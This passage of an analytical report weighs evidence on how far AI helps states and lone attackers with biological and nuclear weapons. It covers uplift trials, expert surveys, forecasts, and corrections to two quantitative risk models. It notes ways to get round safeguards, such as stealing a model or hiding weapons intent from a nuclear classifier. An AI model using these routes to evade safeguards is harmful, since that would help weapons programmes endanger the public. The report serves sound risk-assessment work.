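All these exercises produced only documents, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check whether the biological designs would work. Skilled teams' gains might also shrink in a laboratory, though probably by less than novices' gains, because trained people can carry out the work and recognise bad advice. Hong and colleagues note that AI has sped up trained scientists' work in demonstrations outside weapons research, and suggest that their own novices may have gained so little because they lacked expertise.

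"Well-resourced" can also describe non-state groups such as Aum, which had money and trained scientists. But states are the clearest example, and they may also be the hardest users to keep out. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly capable state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It does not believe states are currently prioritizing this.

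### Why nuclear tests are not public

Nobody has published a comparable trial for nuclear weapons. Biologists can write exam questions from the open literature and check the answers in a laboratory. In nuclear weapons work, governments classify the answers that matter most. A company without access to them can't tell whether its model's answer is dangerously accurate or wrong. The Frontier Model Forum hopes to develop tests that need no classified material, but only for theft and sabotage.

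A government can use its own secret information to test models. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The partnership began in April 2024, and for a year NNSA staff probed Claude for dangerous answers in a secure environment. Anthropic explains how the partnership worked but not what the staff found. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude gave them anything that isn't in a textbook, or whether someone with a nuclear engineering background got more help from it than a beginner.

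The public result was a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that the NNSA had written for sharing with a private company, and the two organisations tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025. The article describes it as a way to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets, so at least one of the imagined users, the spy, works for a state.

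In testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. The classifier could still raise many false alarms in real use. If the test had 300 prompts, about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of them.

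Anthropic has since run the classifier on a share of real conversations. It wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East, but a further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together corrected the mistake. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These results show that the classifier can recognise suspicious conversations, but they don't measure how much those conversations would have helped anyone build a weapon.

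Matthew Gault's WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025) includes criticism of the plan from Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety. Khlaaf dismisses Anthropic's promise as a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. The AI Now Institute has since repeated her criticism.

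Her argument works well for secret design details, but less well for the equipment problems that slowed Iraq and Pakistan, where general engineering knowledge might have helped. The classifier could also miss that kind of help, because an engineer in a secret programme can ask why an industrial machine keeps failing without mentioning weapons.

Anthropic's recent system cards contain very little about radiological and nuclear risks. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a section of less than a page on them, and the June card for Mythos 5 has none. The work may simply be continuing in secret, but the public has detailed results on biology and almost none on nuclear weapons.

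### How little the tests resemble a state programme

Even the biological tests with experts are very small compared with a government weapons programme. The table compares several of the tests with Pakistan's nuclear programme.

| | Who did the work | Time | Physical work | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hong and colleagues** | Novices, working alone | Eight weeks | Yes | Yes |
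| **Zhang and colleagues** | Novices, working alone | Up to 13 hours a task | No | Yes |
| **Anthropic's 2025 planning trial** | Contractors, in groups of 8–10 | Up to two days | No | Yes |
| **Anthropic's 2026 plant biology exercises** | Biologists paired with AI specialists | 16 hours | No | No |
| **Pakistan's nuclear programme** | A national workforce | 18 years | Yes | – |

The plant biology exercises come closest to testing an expert team, but they are the weakest experiments because they had no physical work and no comparison group. The best experiment tested novices, partly because researchers can recruit 153 students for a summer but can't recruit enough governments to compare those with AI to those without it.

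The lack of evidence about state programmes is therefore a poor reason to think that AI helps them either only a little or a lot. The NNSA may know more from its year with Claude, but a red-team exercise that looks for dangerous answers would not measure how much time those answers save a large organisation over several years.

Researchers could test part of this without working on weapons. They could give teams of engineers a faulty process from an ordinary industry, let half the teams use AI for several months, and measure how long each team takes to get the process working. That would show whether AI is more like the Berkeley physicists' papers or more like the colleague whom other laboratories had to hire. The test would leave out secrecy and political interference but measure the kind of help that might matter most to a newcomer state.

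The public evidence so far is concentrated on novices and biology, the case that people worried about terrorism have in mind. There is a little evidence on trained biologists and almost none on the engineers of a newcomer state.

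## What surveyed weapons experts expect

Much of the evidence about states comes from specialists' expectations, because nobody has run an experiment on a government weapons programme. Bajema and Zarka asked specialists about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in a single study, which makes it easier to compare the gains of different actors.

Bajema and Zarka drew on existing literature and a round of interviews to write a survey of about 150 questions. It covered the five stages of a weapons programme, along with operational planning and disinformation. Respondents answered some questions with a rating on a scale and others with written comments. Experts from government, universities and industry then discussed the findings at a workshop and considered how things might develop over the next five to ten years. Bajema and Zarka published the paper, dated September 2025, on 29 January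 2026.

Respondents answered the parts that matched their expertise and could skip questions. Between 20 and 42 people answered each main nuclear question, 29 to 53 answered each biological question, and 17 to 34 answered each chemical question. Bajema and Zarka considered much of the literature speculative and found few historical cases to study, so they favoured people who advise governments.

### Who the specialists expect to gain

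The main finding is that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up what people can already do rather than letting weaker actors catch up. Survey respondents thought most of the added risk would come from actors who already have expertise and resources. The specialists interviewed also thought that states with strong technical staff would gain most, especially from AI systems they had built themselves. Most doubted that AI would fundamentally change the danger from less skilled groups.

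This is hard to reconcile with the workshop's view that AI may help newcomer states more than established nuclear powers. Participants also thought AI would be of limited use to states without classified data, which nearly all newcomers lack. Both of the workshop's views can be right if newcomers gain mainly in production, where ordinary industrial experience is useful, and gain in design only if they get hold of another country's data. Bajema and Zarka warn that such data may become easier to steal as nuclear powers digitise it and build AI into their weapons systems.

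In biology, workshop participants expected AI to help state programmes and trained scientists new to weapons work the most. In chemistry, they also expected people with some background to benefit most.

The main beneficiaries may therefore be people with intermediate skills. A beginner can't act on much of the advice, and a veteran weapons designer already knows most of it, but someone in between can use it and still needs it. This is an inference, since Bajema and Zarka never rank all the actors on one scale, and experienced state biological programmes don't fit the pattern neatly. A bioengineering researcher similarly argues in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI already beats experts at some design tasks and so extends what moderately skilled people can do, though these people would still need access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. Anthropic's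 plant biology exercises, in which ordinary biologists did about as well as specialists, also fit this view.

The actors in the middle differ by weapon, though. For nuclear weapons, they are governments with an industrial base. For biological weapons, they could be a few scientists working for a state, for a terrorist group or for themselves. Aum, for example, had trained scientists who lacked weapons experience. The finding supports the claim that AI help with nuclear weapons goes to states, but it doesn't settle whether states or non-state groups gain more from AI help with biological weapons.

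Workshop participants noted that private firms are keeping more biological data to themselves while public databases face funding cuts. If this continues, it may favour states and large companies, because the best specialised models may belong to whoever can pay for the data.

Survey respondents expected AI's largest near-term effects to be in planning, operational support and disinformation. They overwhelmingly agreed that disinformation could make a biological attack worse. A small group can spread false reports of an outbreak almost as easily as a government can, so disinformation is the kind of help that least fits the description of AI as an accelerator rather than an equaliser.

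### Does attention to biology hide nuclear risks?

Bajema and Zarka think people writing about AI and biology exaggerate the biological danger because they concentrate on what AI would let someone do and neglect whether anyone wants to do it. For this reason, they worry that the focus on biology may leave nuclear and chemical risks "underexplored".

Specialists complained in interviews that risk analysts credit attackers with too much originality, when most non-state groups and many states stick to methods they know. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which draws on interviews with experienced biosecurity professionals, adds that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier. If every option gets easier at once, an attacker has little new reason to choose a biological weapon. This argument makes sense for groups that choose weapons by cost and effect,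 but less so for an apocalyptic cult.

These are good reasons to lower estimates of biological risk, but not to raise estimates of nuclear risk. Governments that want a first nuclear weapon are also rare, so accounting for intent lowers both estimates. Bajema and Zarka's main example of a neglected nuclear risk is that several nuclear-armed states are testing or using AI in early warning and targeting, which could cause a crisis to escalate by mistake. That danger may well deserve more attention, but it is a different problem because those states already have nuclear weapons.

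They reach a modest conclusion about nuclear weapons programmes, which they sum up as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They think AI could make a programme run better without opening the field to actors who were shut out before. They also expect AI to change nuclear weapons development less dramatically than biological or chemical weapons development, so biology may deserve more attention than nuclear weapons. Their complaint about the imbalance in attention holds only if that imbalance is larger than the difference in risk, and they measure neither.

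Only actors with a weapons programme can benefit from making one more efficient, and in the nuclear case those actors are states. If AI allowed a programme to use smaller sites and fewer staff, the programme would be easier to hide. So even if AI didn't increase the number of actors able to build a bomb, it could help one of them finish undetected.

A newer survey suggests that nuclear concern often centres on existing arsenals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (September 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and lists "nuclear integration" among their urgent concerns. The term appears to mean using AI in existing nuclear systems, not helping newcomers acquire nuclear weapons.

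### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Bajema and Zarka's respondents described where AI might help but did not estimate how much it would change the chance of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such estimates for biology in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78 percent had a doctorate and 59 percent knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

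The median expert in the survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. Participants then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios about what AI could do. For a scenario in which AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

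Most participants thought AI would not match a top team until after 2030. But by April 2025, a few months after they answered, Williams and colleagues had found that OpenAI's o3 model did.

If the experts were right about how the test relates to the risk, the risk was already about five times their baseline. There is some reason for doubt, because their median estimate was slightly lower than for the test, at 1.25 percent, in a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, which would be a far greater change than a high test score. The experts may have taken a high score as a sign that AI could also help people in a laboratory, but the trial with 153 novices, which used models from about the same period, later found no clear benefit on its main measure.

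A conditional forecast also does not isolate the effect of AI passing the test. If AI passed early, it would probably be advancing quickly in other ways too, and the experts may have included those advances in their estimates.

The experts thought protections could undo most of the increase. In the influenza scenario, their estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent if developers kept their leading models proprietary and hard to misuse, and if major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Screening would do less against a government that made its own DNA.

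### What forecasters changed after the novice trial

The institute later asked a new panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the novice trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their forecasts and how they revised their views after seeing the results. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast that 40 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16 percent, and the actual result was 5.2 percent. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain, but expertise in virology did not seem to help people predict what beginners would manage.

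Before seeing the results, the median forecaster put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. That matches the earlier baseline, even though AI had since passed the virology test. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier panel's 1.5 percent, although the people were different and the new definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

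Parry and colleagues also asked the panel what it would think if a 2026 trial found a large effect. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if AI made no difference. A fivefold increase in novices' success would therefore only slightly more than double the estimated risk.

One possible explanation for these numbers is that novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3 percent, and everyone else for 0.2. Multiplying the novices' share by five gives 0.5, for a total of 0.7 percent. On this reading, forecasters attribute about two-thirds of the original risk to accidents and to people with more training, including those who work for governments. Parry and colleagues did not ask for such a breakdown, and median estimates need not add up this way. Forecasters may instead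 have thought that success in the trial is only limited evidence of success in an attack.

The question covered accidental and deliberate releases and did not separate states from terrorists, so these forecasts can't show who gains most from AI. Finding that out would require separate estimates for each kind of actor, such as the lone-attacker estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

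### How far to trust the answers

Participants in the two epidemic surveys made opposite mistakes. Those in the earlier survey expected AI to take years longer than it did to reach a given level on a test, while those in the later one expected AI to help novices much more than it did. Bajema and Zarka's respondents could have made either mistake. The laboratory trial has since given some support to their expectations about novices, but no comparable study has tested their expectations about states.

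Bajema and Zarka collected over 200 pages of survey results but published no percentages, only phrases such as "most respondents agreed". Readers can't tell whether "most" means 55 percent or 95. Even percentages would be imprecise because the samples were small. If 12 out of 20 randomly chosen specialists agreed with a statement, the true share among all specialists could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent, and the surveyed specialists were not randomly chosen. Much of the published summary also records agreement that AI *can* help with a task, which is easy to accept and does not show how much it would help.

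Comparisons between weapons need particular care, because respondents mostly answered questions in their own field. If nuclear specialists are more sceptical of new technology than biologists, the survey would show a smaller effect on nuclear weapons even if the real effects were equal.

Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. They may know a great deal about their own governments' programmes, but they have to judge a newcomer's programme from outside, often using the same histories of Iraq, Pakistan and the Soviet Union, so their agreement with those histories is not independent confirmation. Only about 3 percent of the roughly 1,500 experts invited to the earlier epidemic survey completed it, and those willing to spend 5 to 15 hours on the subject may have been more worried about it than their colleagues.

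All of Bajema and Zarka's answers also predate the models of 2026. They expected their assessment to become outdated quickly, for instance if AI came to match human knowledge in every field. Anthropic's later claim that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors is consistent with their view of who gains most, but newer models may also help novices more than earlier ones did.

How much more AI could help novices depends on why those in the trial did badly. Bajema and Zarka's specialists put great weight on tacit knowledge. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND analysed participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI often gave incorrect advice, according to a notice in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Such errors should become rarer as models improve, and beginners would benefit most because they are the least able to spot a mistake.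 The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed still expects slow progress. Its median forecast is that 7 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

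## Two quantitative models: hidden state nuclear programmes and lone biological attackers

Bajema and Zarka's specialists named the actors they expected to gain from AI but did not say how much each would gain. Two publications from 2025 attempt numerical estimates. Allison and Herzog model a race between governments that hide nuclear programmes and the inspectors and intelligence agencies that look for them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates how often one person or a very small group might start an epidemic.

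Allison and Herzog offer their model as a way to organise thinking, not as a prediction. Herzog (2025) reports in *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award* that the Society for Risk Analysis honoured their article as one of the year's best. The model deserves a close check because it is one of the few attempts to quantify how much AI could help newcomer states.

### A race between hiding and finding

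The model gives each side a score with no units. P measures how well technology helps a government hide a weapons programme, and D measures how well the rest of the world can detect one. P covers 3D printing, machine tools and simulation software as well as AI. Because most analysts think detection is well ahead today, Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so P minus D starts at −30.

P then grows along an S-curve towards a ceiling of 120, which stands for the physical limits on any programme:

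P = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the time in years and g sets the speed. The model has three speeds.

| Scenario | P first doubles about every | g | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow AI** | 3 years | 0.23 | Trends of 2000–2020 continue, and AI levels off at the standard of a good graduate student |
| **Medium AI** | 25 months | 0.33 | The time between two generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3 |
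| **Fast AI** | 7 months | 1.19 | The pace at which some AI abilities were doubling in 2025 |

D rises in steps, because governments have usually improved monitoring only after a crisis. It gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 more in year 7.

The gap determines the chance that the world detects an attempt:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The 0.10 is a floor. However far ahead the hiding government gets, monitoring still has a 10 percent chance of finding something.

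The model also uses an estimate of how often states start secret weapons programmes. About ten technically advanced states know the whole process of making nuclear fuel but have no weapons. Allison and Herzog give each a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a programme, which makes 0.05 attempts a year in total, or one every twenty years. The model multiplies that rate by the chance of escaping detection and adds up the results over ten years to get R, the expected number of undetected attempts.

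### The slow-AI case, worked through

With slow AI, the hiding government catches up after D has risen to 55. Setting P equal to 55 gives e^(−0.23t) = 0.236, so t is about 6.3 years.

| Year | P | D | Gap | Chance that an attempt escapes detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | Almost zero |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 3% |
| 6.3 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 45% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 86% |
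| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 90% |

Nearly all the risk comes in the last four years. Adding up the risk gives an R of about 0.16, close to the 0.17 that Allison and Herzog report. The model's expected number of attempts is 0.5 per decade, so about a third of attempts would go undetected.

R can be larger than 1, so it is not a probability. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R). For slow AI, that is 1 − e^(−0.17), or 16 percent.

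| Scenario | Expected undetected attempts in ten years (R) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow AI** | 0.17 | 16% |
| **Medium AI** | 0.26 | 23% |
| **Fast AI** | 0.40 | 33% |
| **Fast AI, more states tempted** | 1.44 | 76% |
| **Fast AI, more states tempted, much better detection** | 0.90 | 59% |

The number of attempts is fixed in the first three rows, so faster AI only makes attempts harder to detect. R could not exceed 0.45 in these rows even if AI improved much faster than the fast scenario assumes, because the world would still detect a tenth of the 0.5 attempts.

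In the last two rows, governments notice that hiding has become easier, so the attempt rate rises with the gap. It reaches 2.5 times its starting level at a gap of 40 points and approaches four times the starting level at larger gaps. Allison and Herzog envisage two or three more states starting secret programmes.

"Much better detection" is a crash programme with three large upgrades, in years 1, 3 and 6, that total 32 points. With fast AI and a fixed attempt rate, it only lowers R from 0.40 to 0.39, because it delays P overtaking D by only about four months, from month 13 to month 17. It helps much more when states respond to the gap, because the upgrades keep the later gap near 38 points instead of above 60, so fewer governments try. Under fast AI, better detection therefore works mainly by discouraging attempts rather than catching them.

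With slow AI, the crash programme cuts R by 98 percent, to 0.003. Detection then stays ahead for the whole decade, as Allison and Herzog write. They also write that the crossover never comes, but P would overtake D after about 10.3 years, just past the end of the calculation. On the model's assumptions, the programme delays the crossover by about four years.

### Errors in the printed model

The article prints the detection formula four times, twice with the wrong sign. In equation 2 and Appendix A, the chance of detection rises as the hiding government pulls ahead. Equation 5, shown above, and Appendix B have the correct sign. The published results must come from the correct version, because equation 2 would reverse them, giving about 0.32 undetected attempts with slow AI and 0.05 with fast AI.

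The slip appears in the typeset version from *Risk Analysis*, which published the article in September 2025. Allison and Herzog posted that version online that December.

A second problem is that the model puts today's chance of detection well above the target it was meant to match. Allison and Herzog say they chose the 0.4 in the formula to match the international inspectors' target of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions of material. But at the starting gap of −30, equation 5 gives a hidden programme less than one chance in 100,000 of escaping detection. The formula gives a 90 percent chance of detection only when the hiding government is about 5 points behind.

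Replacing 0.4 with about 0.07 would give 90 percent detection at the start. The ten-year total for slow AI would hardly change (about 0.18), but roughly a quarter of it would fall in the first five years instead of almost none. The crash programme would cut the slow-AI risk by about 70 percent instead of 98.

The article also overstates the value of a higher detection floor, claiming that raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 halves the risk in the fast-AI cases. In the formula, the chance of escaping detection is proportional to one minus the floor, so it would fall from 0.90 to 0.85 of its value without a floor, a cut of about 6 percent. R would fall from 0.40 to 0.38. Halving the risk would take a floor of 0.55. In Allison and Herzog's sensitivity test, lowering the floor from 0.25 to 0.05 adds only about a quarter to the risk, which is consistent with the smaller effect.

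The figures for tempted states don't quite follow from the printed settings either. Recalculating them gives about 1.34 for fast AI instead of 1.44, and 0.42 for medium AI instead of 0.36. The simulations may have used a sharper response to the gap than the article states. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, and fast AI still comes out as the most dangerous case. The article's advice to governments is less secure, because it depends on the details that are wrong.

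### What the race leaves out

The most important assumption is P's ceiling of 120. D reaches only 59 on current trends and 82 with the crash programme, so the hiding government always gets ahead eventually, and the speed of AI affects only when. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings from 100 to 140, all well above D. But if an enrichment plant will always be hard to hide, the true ceiling might be below D, and then even very fast AI would never put the hiding government ahead.

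The model also assumes that the ability to hide a programme grows as fast as AI does. With fast AI, P rises from 20 to 105 in three years. But better AI does not by itself make a building smaller or a power line less visible. Montgomery objects that states struggle to adopt new technology and fit it into existing programmes, which is a reason to expect P to lag well behind AI.

The attempt rate is uncertain too. Allison and Herzog compare their rate of 0.05 a year with the four secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991. Without Iraq and North Korea, whose efforts began earlier, there are two in 34 years, or 0.06 a year. That is close to their figure, but two cases are compatible with any rate from about 0.01 to 0.2, and R is proportional to the rate. The count also excludes any programmes that have not been discovered.

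Most importantly, R counts undetected attempts, not finished weapons. In this model, AI can make an attempt harder to detect but not faster or more likely to succeed, although the histories of Iraq and Pakistan suggest those effects. An undetected programme could still fail because of bad management, as several on Hymans's list did.

The model also tests each attempt for detection only once, when it begins. If inspectors instead had a 10 percent chance of finding a programme each year, a ten-year programme would finish undetected 35 percent of the time. If AI shortened the programme by a year and a half, as in the earlier example of faster troubleshooting, that figure would rise to 41 percent. Allison and Herzog treat AI's technical help and the risk of detection separately, and a model built this way would connect them.

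### How often a lone attacker might start an epidemic

Righetti defines a lone attacker as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a government or terrorist organisation, which would include Bruce Ivins but not Aum Shinrikyo. An epidemic means an outbreak of a disease that spreads between people and kills more than 10,000 within three years.

His model is a chain like the earlier one with invented numbers, but he draws its values from case studies, comparisons with other crimes, interviews and a survey. It multiplies six quantities:

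1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
3. the share of those who would also succeed in practice, which includes getting materials and avoiding arrest
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three kinds of people. In the next table, an arrow shows a value that changes with AI.

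| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| **Could make the virus** | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| **Would succeed in practice** | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| **Would try, per million people per year** | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

"With AI" here means with a future system that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus in three months, and that helps them write attack plans a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The estimates assume that nobody adds new protections in response.

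For science graduates, the estimate without AI is 20 million × 1 percent × 26 percent, or 52,000 people who could carry out an attack. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, a successful release happens about once in 640 years. With AI, 572,000 people could carry out an attack, each is twice as likely to try in a given year, and the interval falls to 29 years.

For trained biologists, the same calculation gives one release about every 170 years without AI and one every 85 years with it. They therefore account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. They are few, but much more capable than people without that training and, in Righetti's judgement, ten times as likely to try. With AI, nearly four-fifths of the risk comes from the untrained group.

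Righetti estimates that a release has a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people on average. Multiplying the estimates for each step leading to an epidemic gives an annual chance of about 0.15 percent without AI and a little over 1 percent with it.

The summary tables mislabel the third quantity as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". The calculation uses it as the share who succeed. If the label were correct, trained biologists would be more likely to be caught than novices, and the risk with AI would rise to about 2.7 percent a year.

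### How wide the estimates are

Righetti gives each result as three percentiles. He thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile and a 5 percent chance that it is above the 95th. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures. The table shows the median of their answers for each percentile.

| | 5th | 50th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|
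| **Annual chance of an epidemic** | | | |
| Righetti, without AI | 0.02% | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| Righetti, with AI | 0.15% | 1.0% | 13% |
| Reviewers, without AI | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Reviewers, with AI | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| **Expected deaths a year** | | | |
| Righetti, without AI | 146 | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| Righetti, with AI | 1,200 | 14,000 | 305,000 |
| Reviewers, without AI | 100 | 2,000 | 68,000 |
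| Reviewers, with AI | 550 | 8,000 | 250,000 |

Righetti's middle estimate of the risk is seven times higher with AI, but his range for the risk without AI already spans a factor of 70. His lowest figure with AI is the same as his middle figure without it. The ratio between the risks with and without AI is still less uncertain than either risk, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, affects both.

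The reviewers' middle estimates are close to Righetti's, but their worst-case estimate with AI is 3.3 percent a year, compared with his 13 percent. The similar middle estimates are weaker support for his figures than they seem, because the reviewers had read his analysis before giving their own.

Specialists disagree much more about the individual steps. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could do it with online resources. In the survey behind the model, experts' estimates of success in the laboratory ranged over several powers of ten. Respondents also split over whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic, with one group answering near yes and the other near no. Righetti gave those answers little weight and relied largely on private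 conversations for his 20 percent estimate. He withheld some of the reasoning because it is sensitive, which was responsible but means outsiders can't check one of the six numbers.

The novice trial by Hong and colleagues is the best available test of whether AI has reached the level the model assumes. The rough 95 percent interval for AI's effect runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better, so a 10-point improvement looks unlikely for AI models from mid-2025. However, participants worked on stand-in tasks and had eight weeks instead of three months.

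More time would probably help only a few attackers. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month of work, about a third would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. The survey's answers imply that most of the science graduates who succeed without AI would be the rare ones who work for a year or more. Because most novices give up early, AI would have to make them much faster to change the total. A government has less of this problem, since it can pay people to keep working.

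In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses, which raises the maximum harm any attacker could cause. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1 to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to about 50,000 a year, mainly because Righetti assumes each epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. He thinks a novice is unlikely to find such a virus alone, since professional research groups struggle to do so. The same help might be more useful to state laboratories, which his model excludes.

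### How many people and governments try

Both models depend heavily on whether AI makes more actors try, which nobody has measured. In Allison and Herzog's model, assuming that AI tempts more states to try raises the fast-AI result from 0.40 to 1.44, a far bigger increase than moving from slow to fast AI. Righetti assumes that AI doubles the share of people without biology doctorates who try. If that share stayed the same, the annual risk with AI would be about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1 percent, so the doubling accounts for nearly half of AI's effect.

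The assumption is reasonable in both cases, but neither model has evidence for its size. Righetti's starting rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million per year, is a compromise between about 0.01, based on past cases of biological terrorism, and 0.1, based on publicly known plots to kill American presidents. The official record may also be badly incomplete. It shows about 0.3 incidents a year involving ricin in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intend to use the poison.

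A chatbot's confident answers might persuade a scientist with a grudge, but a government also weighs its alliances, its rivals and the risk of an attack on its plants. Allison and Herzog leave out these political causes to isolate the effect of technology. That makes the model clearer, but it also means the 1.44 figure is a guess about politics based only on technology.

### Why the results cannot be ranked

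The two models' results are not directly comparable, because an undetected nuclear attempt is an early stage of a programme and an epidemic is the final harm. Going from slow to fast AI adds 0.23 undetected attempts per decade in Allison and Herzog's model, while AI adds about 0.09 epidemics per decade in Righetti's. The higher figure for states therefore does not show that they gain more from AI.

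The next table puts both models on a yearly scale and shows the last step each one covers. The figures for lone attackers' attempts assume that people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed, which Righetti does not claim.

| Per year | Lone attackers, without → with AI | States, slow → fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts** | 2.6 → 5.2 | 0.05, unless more states are tempted |
| **Undetected attempts** | Not estimated | 0.017 → 0.040 |
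| **Virus released or weapon finished** | 0.008 → 0.056 | Not estimated |
| **Epidemic or nuclear use** | 0.0015 → 0.010 | Not estimated |
| **Expected deaths** | 2,000 → 14,000 | Not estimated |

Lone attackers make far more attempts than governments do, but almost all of those attempts fail. A government's attempt is probably much more likely to succeed, since three of the ten nuclear projects on Hymans's list that began in or after 1970 did. There is no comparison for the stages that would show whether this better chance of success makes up for the small number of governments.

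Completing the states' column would require three more estimates: the chance that an undetected programme produces a weapon, with and without AI; the chance that the new nuclear power uses it or causes a war in which someone uses a nuclear weapon; and the number of deaths if that happens. The total would also have to account for deaths the weapon might prevent, for example by deterring an invasion, and for deaths in military strikes on detected programmes.

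Whether AI adds more harm through lone biological attackers or hidden nuclear programmes depends on assumptions that neither model makes. AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year in Righetti's model and 0.023 undetected nuclear attempts a year in Allison and Herzog's. For the two to be equally harmful, each extra attempt would have to cause an average of about 520,000 deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of undetected attempts produce a weapon and that one new nuclear power in twenty ends up in a nuclear war. One attempt in 40 would then lead to war, and the average war would have to kill about 21 million people. If AI also led more states to try, it would add 0.127 attempts a year, and the break-even toll would fall to about 4 million per war. One bomb on one city would probably kill fewer people than either toll, while a war between two nuclear powers could kill more.

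Even with those estimates, the two models could be compared only if they described the same AI. Righetti compares a world with a certain level of AI ability to one without it, while Allison and Herzog compare three speeds of progress and have no case without AI. Their P also combines AI with other technology, so part of the difference between slow and fast progress may come from better 3D printers. A fair comparison would estimate the effect of one AI system, with the same model safeguards, on both kinds of actor over the same ten years.

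It would also have to include more actors, because neither model covers state biological programmes or organised groups like Aum. Righetti says that state programmes and well-resourced groups need separate analysis, and he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI of this ability. The specialists and Anthropic's exercises suggest that trained teams would gain the most among biological actors, so the risk he left out could be larger than the risk he estimated.

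## Whether AI risk policies give state nuclear programmes too little weight

The large AI companies publish risk policies, which list the dangers they test new models for and the protections they will add if a model proves dangerous. The policies also describe, usually in a phrase, the kind of attacker each company has in mind, so they are a good place to check whether the companies focus too much on terrorists and too little on states.

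"Too little weight" could mean that people discuss state nuclear programmes less than the risk warrants, that companies test too little for them, or that companies and governments guard too little against them. The policies can show what companies choose to discuss in writing and which tests they promise to run, but not which tests they run in private. They also can't show whether protection is too weak, which depends on how large the risk is and what inspectors and intelligence services already do about it.

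### What the policies cover

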